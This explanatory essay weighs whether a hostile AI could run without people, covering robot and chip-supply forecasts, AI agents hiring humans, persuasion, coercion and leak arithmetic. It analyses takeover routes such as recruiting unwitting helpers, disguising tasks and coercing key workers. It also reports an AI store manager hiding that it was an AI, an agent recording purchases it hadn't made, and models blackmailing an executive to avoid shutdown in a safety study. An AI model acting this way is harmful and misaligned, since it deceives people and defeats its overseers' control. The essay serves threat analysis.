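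An AI could know how to do all this and still fail the test because people hadn't given it the robots. Cotra doubts that this gap would last more than a couple of years. She expects that AI companies will already have automated much of the work with earlier systems, so they could quickly bring in the latest ones. She also expects a period when nobody can tell whether the AIs are self-sufficient, because people will still be doing odd jobs and it won't be clear how hard those people would be to replace.

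RAND's requirement that an AI be able to run without human maintainers seems to set a lower bar than Cotra's standard of self-sufficiency. Michael Vermeer, who led the 2025 study, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, so the AI would still have to kill the survivors after society collapsed. An AI that could run for ten years on existing chips might manage that without being able to make new ones, so it could threaten human survival before it met Cotra's standard.

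### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three stages that a sector of the economy might pass through. She imagines removing all the people from a sector and asks what would happen to its output. In farming today, output would fall to nothing, because tractors need people to operate them. A sector reaches adequacy when machines alone could produce anything at all, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person who teams up with a computer can only make it play worse.

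In these invented figures, people and AIs working together produce 100:

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 40 |
| Parity | 31 | 30 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 1 |

The two columns don't have to add up to 100, because people and machines make each other more productive.

Cotra applies the stages to AI research and to AI production, meaning chips, chip plants, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years and would not be totally shocked if it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more after that. She thinks the resulting AIs would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mostly require installing them in enough places and building enough robots.

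The best recent evidence on research comes from Google DeepMind. In October 2026, the news site Decrypt reported, the company said that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Without people, research could run at less than 12% of its present speed, because the remaining 12% of changes may be the easy ones and may depend on decisions that people made elsewhere. Cotra guesses that a company staffed only by today's agents would get stuck within weeks. But the 88% figure doesn't rule out adequacy, since people may be steering work that AIs could have finished alone, only more slowly or less well.

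In November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), this means that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This process is still far from working without scientists.

Adequacy in production would fall slightly short of self-sufficiency. Suppose the world had 60 million AI chips that each lasted six years, and automated plants could make a million a year with no people on site. The stock would shrink to 6 million, at which point the plants would be replacing chips as fast as they wore out. The AIs would survive on a tenth of their former hardware, but they would meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency only once they could also build more plants.

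### Ten years or fifty

In a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra said self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

Lee has written about robots for years and has learned to expect delays. He once visited Starship, a company whose wheeled, box-shaped robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere, even though, as far as he could tell, getting there had not required a technological breakthrough.

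One of his doubts about humanoid robots concerns their hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements. Dancing is fairly easy for robots, but picking something up without crushing it is hard. Cotra leans towards thinking that today's robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, and that better AI would make the existing bodies much more useful.

Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives some good evidence for her side. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled machines since the late 1940s, and have since used such machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. A clumsy hand can evidently do a lot if a capable mind controls it, although many of those amputees also had a good hand. Lee partly agrees. He thinks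 cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, though someone might first have to fit the world's machines with bigger knobs.

He is more worried about reliability. With food and rest, a human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A robot is no use to a business if it has to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. AgiBot, one of the largest makers of humanoid robots, seems to agree that this is difficult. It told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that building a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it over the long term are "entirely separate challenges" (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

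An AI that had killed everyone might accept much worse robots than a business would, because it couldn't hire people instead. A robot that works around the clock puts in 168 hours a week. If it broke down once a week and other robots needed 40 hours to repair it, repairs would take up about 24% of all the robots' labour, which would be wasteful but survivable. If each repair took 168 hours, the robots would have no time for anything else. But companies have to build the robots first, and they won't build millions of machines that lose money.

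Lee also thinks companies will usually have better options than humanoid robots. A simpler machine fixed to the factory floor can often do 90% of a job more cheaply, as long as a person brings it the parts. He therefore expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and keep hiring people for the rest. Similarly, a reader quoted in *Contra EY* wrote in 2022 that even the most automated factories relied on people to load raw materials, move half-finished products between lines, test the results, and adjust the machinery before it could make anything else.

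Sales of ordinary industrial robots fit Lee's view. The International Federation of Robotics reported in September 2026, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, that the number in use had more than doubled in seven years. Factories installed over 600,000 in 2025, and the federation forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. At that growth rate, about 7% a year, annual sales would take ten years to double. If Cotra's forecast is right, most of the change will have to come from another kind of machine.

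She suggests two routes. The first is general-purpose robots, which she expects to take over the remaining awkward jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. The second is tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which superintelligent systems might develop by directing people and robots in laboratories. Lee expects that route to take decades. This raises the dispute about experiments again, which counting robots can't settle.

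### Counting the robots

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots in the first year and double their output every year after that. By the end of year n they have made

10,000 × (2^n − 1)

robots. The total is about 5.1 million after nine years and passes 10 million in year ten.

Lee says it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. Under the same formula, the number of robots passes 100 million in year 14 and a billion in year 17, so he and Cotra may not disagree much about how fast production can grow. They do disagree about whether the first year has happened yet, because Cotra thinks today's humanoids may already count as a good prototype, while Lee is waiting for one as capable and durable as a person.

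If they do count, production is ahead of the example. Buyers installed about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Fortune (2026) reported that another research firm, Omdia, counted more than 13,000 shipped that year. Makers shipped over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026, more than 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments only match the third quarter's, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000. If shipments then doubled every year, the cumulative total would pass 10 million in 2033.

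Forecasters expect slower growth than that. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives projections of 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, a rise of about 70% a year. If that pace continued, the total shipped would reach 10 million around the end of 2034, only about a year later than at the faster rate.

Binder thinks the build-up could be much faster once an AI can do any job that a person can do remotely. He used official American tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 to calculate how quickly an economy could grow if it built robots as its workers. Its output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Starting from today's economy would take longer, with electricity generation needing about four years to double for the first time, but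 robot production could still reach tens of millions within a few years. The tables include the steel that goes into a machine tool but not the knowledge of the people who made it, so Binder's result depends on AIs having that knowledge or acquiring it quickly.

Lee said a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids would be a sign he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing. The 2026 figures look like the start of such a takeoff, but few of the robots are doing work that an AI would need. The market research firm IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments.

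The robots now working in factories have narrow jobs. In Chinese clothing factories, robots from a company called Aitu are learning to separate pieces of fabric, and the company says they succeed 97% of the time with one type of cloth. At one piece every ten seconds, that would mean a failure about every five and a half minutes. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), Aitu's general manager says humanoids can do individual steps well but can't yet run a whole production process without people. Executives in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) say the machines still struggle when a task departs from its programmed routine. This is a problem for the AI because dealing with such departures is much of what the remaining people in an automated factory do.

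Ten million robots might also replace many more than ten million people, or many fewer. If they worked around the clock at human speed, they would do the work of 42 million people on a 40-hour week. At a quarter of human speed, they would replace only about 10 million.

### Worn-out chips and missing experts

The AI's existing chips would limit how long it had to get everything working. Suppose chips last exactly six years, their ages are evenly spread and nobody makes any more. A sixth of them would wear out each year, so half would be gone in three years and all in six.

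When production is growing quickly, though, most chips are new. If output had doubled every year before people disappeared, 89% of the chips would still work after three years and 51% after five. The rest would fail during the sixth year. The AI would keep more of its computing power for longer, then lose it much more abruptly.

Other parts would need attention sooner. *You are Underestimating The Likelihood*, an essay by someone who used to support the hardware in Google's data centres, argues that most people have no idea how often computers break because they never see the constant repairs. A commenter replied that disks, fans and capacitors usually fail before the silicon does, and that an AI could keep enough spare equipment to last ten years without maintenance. That seems possible for the servers. If 5% of them failed each year, independently of one another, 60% would still work after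 ten years. But they share a power supply and a cooling system, and a broken transformer could stop all of them at once.

To make new chips, the AI would need the knowledge of chip plant workers, much of which is tacit. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the plants running again, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings on a particular machine prevent a particular fault.

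Cotra answers that companies will train AIs on this knowledge while the workers are still there, because automating their jobs is profitable. She adds that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee doubts that the first would be as profitable as it sounds. He suspects that chip plants have already automated most of their routine tasks, and that replacing the remaining staff would save wages but not produce many more chips. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that a shortage of trained people seems to be holding back new plants in the United States. If so, an AI with their skills would be worth far more than their wages. This is Cotra's stronger answer, because the AI would also have learned those skills before anybody disappeared.

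Trial and error would be slow in a chip plant. According to *Contra EY*, turning raw material into a complex chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks. At that rate, an AI could complete only 13 to 22 consecutive runs in six years. It could learn faster by testing single steps without waiting for a finished chip and by trying many variations at once. But a fault that showed up only at the end of a run and took several runs to trace would still be a serious problem.

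Collier also asked about the thousands of suppliers further up the chain, where there may be less money in training an AI for each job. *Contra EY* shows how long these chains can be by citing *I, Pencil*, a pamphlet that traces a pencil back to loggers, railways, graphite mines and rubber producers. Cotra again answers that general-purpose robots wouldn't need special training for every supplier. Her ten-year forecast therefore depends heavily on robots that can handle unfamiliar work.

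### From tens of millions to a few thousand

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AIs, and Lee didn't dispute that, but nobody seems to have counted. Cotra would like someone to go through the whole supply chain, work out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track how that number changes.

The table assumes that the number needed today is 30 million and that it falls in proportion to the work that machines take over.

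| Share of the work that machines do | People needed for today's AIs | People needed if AI production grows 20-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None of today's human work | 30 million | 600 million |
| 95% | 1.5 million | 30 million |
| 99% | 300,000 | 6 million |
| 99.9% | 30,000 | 600,000 |
| 99.99% | 3,000 | 60,000 |

Binder uses the same arithmetic to show that a few jobs that only people could do wouldn't stop an economic boom. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it required more workers. But a hostile AI that expanded production that much would still need as many people as before, and it could reduce that number faster by keeping production small.

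Lee's experience with self-driving cars is relevant to the bottom rows. He says that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and that predicting how long it would take to reach 99.99% proved very hard. If supply chains are similar, the number of people needed could fall from tens of millions to hundreds of thousands fairly quickly and then stay there for years.

Distance would make it harder to reduce the number further. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Keeping one worker on call around the clock takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so 10,000 mines, power stations and factories would need about 42,000 people, even if most of them rarely had work to do. Cotra asked whether millions of robots and only thousands of people might be enough. Lee said no, though he wasn't sure whether the number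 of people needed was in the millions or the hundreds of millions. An AI could reduce the problem by using fewer sites or flying its workers around, but it would then be more vulnerable to a breakdown at any one site.

Cotra considers this number important because it affects how an AI could take over. No AI could secretly control 30 million workers in dozens of countries, though it might control the governments they live under. But 3,000 workers could live in one small town, and she says a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might then be enough to keep the AI running. A government would also find it easier to protect or monitor 3,000 essential workers, if it knew who they were.

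How much those workers would need to know also matters. Cotra imagines untrained people wearing cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible ten years or more before robots can replace people completely, though he expects it would take tens of millions of workers and hopes they would refuse. *The Industrial Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, also treats human labour directed by AI as a stage before fully automated factories. If the AI still depended on experts in chip plants, a few hundred of them could halt production by walking out, but if it could supply their expertise through an earpiece, it could replace them with almost anyone.

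## Whether people would help, knowingly or not

Lee hopes that people would refuse to take a hostile AI's orders through an earpiece, but an unwitting helper would have no reason to refuse. Few voters in Mowshowitz's poll doubted that a superintelligence could get people to do things for money. AI agents have since begun to hire people, with mixed results.

### Jobs posted by software

RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. An agent can connect to the site directly, search for workers and arrange to pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives the platform's own figure of more than 776,000 sign-ups in its first weeks.

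For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected the 303 job posts that were publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine came through connections meant for software. A person can use those too, so this doesn't prove that an AI acted alone. But one account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds between them, which suggests that nobody was typing them by hand.

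One agent offered $10 for a photograph of a glacier with its location attached. Another wanted somebody to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. One account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body", and received 31 applications. An automated system posted seven jobs to phone an organisation and send back the answers in a machine-readable format. Some other posts asked for help with fraud or impersonation. The median pay was $25 per worker.

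There is much less evidence that anyone did the work. Only 37 of the 303 posts had the status "completed", and 35 of those recorded no worker. One of the researchers applied for a trivial job, did it and sent proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter also earned nothing. These results come from the site's first weeks. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, has since mentioned live projects, including an AI-managed laundromat.

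Workers on RentAHuman know that the site exists for AI agents, but they can't tell whether a particular employer is one. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 posts, including all 99 that came through software connections. Workers also see only the task and not its purpose, which matters more for a hostile AI's plans.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent that can hire people gains all their physical abilities. Most of the jobs the paper lists are harmless, such as tasting food, attending a meeting or surveying a school in Haiti. The argument is sound for jobs that almost anyone can do, but weaker for repairing a transformer, which takes training and permission to enter the site.

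### An AI as the boss

No legal system recognises an AI as an employer, as JURIST points out, so somebody else has to sign the contracts. Andon Labs, a safety start-up, has done this in the best-documented pilots. In 2025 it helped Anthropic test an agent that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and could ask Andon Labs staff to restock it for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, and at one point the agent promised to deliver goods in person.

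Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco in April 2026. It signed a three-year lease and gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and the instruction to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, commissioned a mural, interviewed applicants by phone and hired staff. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna chose not to tell applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would make hiring harder.

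Luna found workers but managed them poorly. One employee called his supervisor "a damn near non-entity" in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes how Luna wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it, while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look up its rules and decide whether the worker was a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the decision. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

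Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. It then suggested using the high-speed oven, until the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Another of the company's agents took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists, lost track of several and recorded purchases it hadn't made. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, said agents do well with a single task but struggle with a hundred at once.

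A superintelligence would presumably remember its own rules, but the baristas could correct Mona because they knew what a café is for. Helpers who don't know a job's purpose can't notice when the instructions defeat it, so an AI that hides its purpose loses some of the benefit of hiring people with common sense.

The AI managers also had a lot of support that a hostile AI might lack. According to Moneywise, Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff, guarantees their pay and still approves significant purchases. A hostile AI would need a person or company to provide similar support, such as the human ally who rents the servers in Karnofsky's scenario.

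### A front with real researchers

People have staffed organisations with workers who don't know whom they serve. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian influence campaign in Latin America that included a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Russian operatives appear to have controlled it through an invented person.

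The centre hired local people, who did much of the research it published. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that these workers "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation". The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough that officials denied them.

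The organisers were human, and OpenAI thought the campaign closely resembled those from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The campaign therefore shows that this kind of staffing works, but not that an AI could arrange it. The staff were also doing real research, which people are happy to do. The operators were less careful. They used ChatGPT to report to their bosses, which revealed information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia (Huo, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*).

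### From opinions to actions

A willing helper is harder to recruit than an unwitting one, because the AI has to win over someone who knows what it is. Experiments show that AI can change people's opinions, at least for a while.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants in Britain. People talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue and then rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. The most persuasive set-up moved them about 16 points on average compared with a control group, and about 26 points if they had started out opposed. In one of the experiments, 36 to 42% of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

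People are harder to persuade when they have already taken sides. Lin and colleagues tested 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). A model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found effects of about 10 points. Most people presumably feel at least as strongly about helping a machine overthrow humanity as about an election.

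Another experiment measured choices that cost people money. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid 1,242 people to take part in an online quiz, with bonuses for correct answers. Some of the quiz takers chatted with a person paid to influence their answers, and others with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers followed the model's advice about 68% of the time and the human's about 60%. When the model argued for wrong answers, it lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points. But they risked only a small bonus and didn't know the advice was bad.

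People who change their minds often don't act on it, even when little is at stake. In 2006, the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do, for example about exercise. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour by only 0.36. Committing a serious crime for an AI is much more demanding than exercising, so the gap would probably be far wider.

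These averages may not matter much to an AI that needs only a few people. If it talked to a million people and one in 100,000 agreed to help, it would have ten helpers. But it would also have revealed itself to 999,990 people who did not agree, and some of them would tell somebody. An AI could avoid this only by knowing in advance who was likely to agree, and none of these experiments tested whether an AI could know that.

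### Attachment and allegiance

Some people wouldn't need much persuading because they already care about an AI. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it, which would be around 1.2 million of its roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. If one in a thousand of them would take a serious risk for the AI, there would be 1,200 potential helpers. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it could be far lower.

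Users who were attached to an AI model have campaigned, publicly and legally, to keep it available. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company quickly brought the old model back for paying customers. But it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests.

Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes people on Reddit who had come to see their chatbot as a distinct being and were posting its manifestos and appeals for AI rights. They were willing to do errands for what they took to be an AI's own cause. However, Lopez looked for such people, so her examples can't show how common they are, and posting a manifesto takes very little effort.

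A few people have taken much greater risks with an AI's encouragement. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion, which had encouraged him. But the idea seems to have been his own, and agreeing with someone's plan is easier than recruiting them for a new one.

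Others favour giving AI more power for reasons other than affection. In a 2023 talk, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. A similar idea caused a public dispute in November 2026. Axios, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

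Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting an AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report.

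The dispute was between competitors, and Axios's report doesn't establish how many employees hold the view. No one in the report proposes helping a hostile AI. The people who favour handing over decisions expect the AI to use its power well. If they were wrong about a particular system, they would be helping it unwittingly, like the officials who trust Agent-5 in *AI 2027*. A hostile AI might therefore gain more from people who trust it than from people who would knowingly take its side.

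### Threats

An AI that could neither fool nor persuade someone might threaten them instead. It could know things that many people want to hide. Making a threat takes little effort, and the AI would not have to carry it out if the target gave in. Coercion would be more plausible if an AI needed only a few thousand workers, as Cotra suggests it one day might.

There is very little evidence about whether an AI could blackmail people into helping it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave models access to the emails of a fictional company, which revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him in 96% of runs of one version of the test, and models from other developers often did the same. This shows that some models will attempt blackmail in a contrived situation, but not whether a real person would give in,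 because the executive was fictional.

Ransomware provides some indirect evidence about how well an AI could coerce people. Coveware, which helps ransomware victims, reported that only 23% of its cases in the third quarter of 2025 ended in payment. Even those who paid usually had to do so only once, while a person forced to work for an AI would have to keep obeying and would have a new chance to ask for help every day. If each coerced helper independently had a 20% chance of reporting the threat, the chance that at least one of ten would report it would be about 89%.

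The United Nations human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminals were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia and forcing them to run online scams. But the criminals used guards and locked compounds as well as threats. An AI would need robots or willing helpers as guards, so coercion on that scale would not remove its need for other kinds of help.

### Leaks and refusals

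The more people know about a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate how quickly this happens in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He used three secrets that had come out, including the surveillance programmes of America's National Security Agency (NSA), and arrived at a chance of about four in a million per person per year. If people leak independently of one another, the chance of at least one leak is

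1 − (1 − p)^(Nt),

where p is the yearly chance that one person leaks, N is the number of people who know, and t is the number of years. The table gives the result for a secret that has to last three years, first with Grimes's rate and then with a rate of one in a thousand.

| People who know | Four in a million | One in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 3.5% | More than 99.9% |
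| 300,000 | 97% | Practically certain |

Grimes's leak rate is probably too low for this purpose. He counted about 30,000 NSA employees as keeping the secret, but many of them can't have known about the programmes. The people in his examples also mostly thought they were serving their country, whereas helpers who realised that an AI meant to kill their families would have a much stronger reason to talk. On the other hand, he could study only secrets that came out, which makes leaks look more common than they are. Even at his rate, though, an AI could not expect to keep a secret that a whole industry knew.

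Workers can also refuse. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, but other companies took over the work and the project continued. A hostile AI could similarly look for another courier or laboratory assistant if one refused, but it would have fewer alternatives if the engineers at a leading chip plant walked out.

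Recruiting an industry differs from recruiting a few people mainly in how little choice the AI would have about whom to recruit. To find 20 willing helpers anywhere in the world, it would need to win over only one person in 400 million. If it had to keep 900 of the 1,000 engineers at a particular plant, it would need nearly all of them, including people who disliked it. Evidence that AI can attract a few devoted followers is therefore little help in judging whether it could keep the chip supply running with people who knew what it was.

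### Tasks that look ordinary

People who think an AI could get enough help reply that hardly anyone would have to know they were helping it. The leak figures apply only to people who know a secret, and a task can look ordinary even when its purpose isn't. The Latin American researchers had nothing to report because, as far as they knew, they worked for a research centre.

Large numbers of people can contribute to a project without knowing its purpose. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build the first atomic bombs. Some workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, turned dials to keep needles in the right range without knowing that they were enriching uranium. The project did leak, but the most damaging leaks came from people who understood the work, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed information to the Soviet Union. The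 project also had wartime secrecy laws and a government behind it, which an AI in hiding would lack.

Online marketplaces could screen out some dangerous jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules that flagged 52 of the 303 posts on RentAHuman, only one of them wrongly. Rules like these check the post itself for signs of fraud, so they would do little against a harmless-looking job that is dangerous only as part of something larger.

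But not every job can be made to look ordinary. Someone who assembles and tests a device will often have a good guess at what it is for, even if the workers who made its parts have no idea. An AI could give that job to a machine, if it had one, or to people it trusted. It would need only a few of these willing helpers, but each would know a lot and be hard to replace.

The reply is strongest for work that people already do, such as running power stations. If the staff learned that a hostile AI was using some of the electricity, they could not walk out without also cutting power to hospitals and homes. They would have to cut off particular data centres, and somebody would have to tell them which ones.

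## What can be predicted about a smarter agent's plan

Sceptics often ask how an AI would manage without people, such as who would replace a broken transformer or how machines the size of bacteria would run a chip plant. These questions are fair, because anyone can defend any claim about a superintelligence by saying that it would find a way. If many clever people look for a way to keep the power on without human workers and don't find one, that is at least some evidence that none exists.

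Yudkowsky thinks the demand for details is mistaken. A person would have to plan as well as a superintelligence to name its best plan, so he offers his own scenario only as a lower bound. He argues that people can still predict how the contest would end, as they often can in chess.

### Predicting the result without the moves

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge came to believe that all writers face this difficulty when they imagine minds greater than their own.

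Vingean uncertainty, named after Vernor Vinge, means that you can't predict a smarter agent's moves but can still predict something about the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Its programmers couldn't predict all its moves, but they knew it would steer the game towards a win.

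Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences, gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. To be confident of that, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

The example also assumes a car and a road. If the only bridge to the airport had collapsed, the friend's skill would be a much poorer guide to whether Yudkowsky caught his flight. Similarly, many sceptics accept that a hostile AI would plan brilliantly, but question whether any route leads from an internet connection to a working power grid without years of human labour. Defenders can answer them by describing one route that would work, even if the AI would choose a different one.

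Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show where confidence in the game's result comes from. Suppose a player estimates how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its moves at random with the same probabilities. The player makes identical forecasts for both programs at every turn, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. Deep Blue chooses moves because they help it win, so an unexpected move probably has a strength the player missed, while an unexpected move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

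Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Kasparov in *Expected creative surprises*. An observer can't predict Kasparov's moves but can predict that he will win, and each surprising move makes the win more certain. One reader replied that an opponent who moves at random fits the same description, except that the predictable result is a loss. Surprises are therefore informative only to someone who already knows whether the player is any good. When Andon Labs's AI café manager ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, the staff had no reason to take the surprising order as a sign of a brilliant plan.

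Arbital adds that Vingean uncertainty may not apply in a very simple and closed setting, where people may already know the best play. For example, a superintelligence could not beat a careful person at noughts and crosses. The world as a whole is far more complex and open, but parts of it are simple enough for firm predictions. A data centre will stop without electricity, however clever its software is.

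### What a rating leaves out

Chess players express their confidence about results with Elo ratings, which summarise how well each player has done in the past. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

In the Elo rating system for chess, a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics, so it predicts the result but not the moves.

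But chess ratings are calculated from many earlier games, and no AI has a record of takeovers to calculate a rating from. Chess also has fixed rules, and both sides start with equal pieces. An AI without hands would start far behind, because people own the power stations, factories and weapons.

Other differences from chess would help the AI. Chess players can see the whole board, while an AI could hide its plans. It could also bribe people to change sides or invent new technology during the conflict, and chess allows nothing similar. One chess player's gain is always the other's loss, whereas an AI and its opponents could both profit from trade for years.

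### Playing without a queen

Chess players have long made uneven contests fair by giving odds, which means the stronger player starts with fewer pieces. In the 2023 post *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used this practice to test whether intelligence always wins. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1,100, compared with 3,549 for the chess engine Stockfish 14. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gave titotal about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning.

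When the chess engine Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. When it was missing two bishops, they won about half. When it was missing only a rook, they needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win. titotal concluded that a big enough advantage in resources can defeat any amount of intelligence. If people caught a hostile AI early, it might face all the world's armed forces while still relying on people for its electricity.

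Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this purpose, because it assumes that the other side will play almost perfectly. In a hopeless position, it doesn't look for the moves a person would find hardest to answer. The developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since built versions that do. According to a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, they train these versions against networks that imitate human players.

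Training the engine for odds games made a large difference. In March 2024, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), an ordinary version of the engine played the grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights. Navara won six games, lost two and drew two. In December a specially trained version gave the same odds to Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's. Liang won one game, lost six and drew seven. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) also reports an unofficial match in which a specialised network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2.

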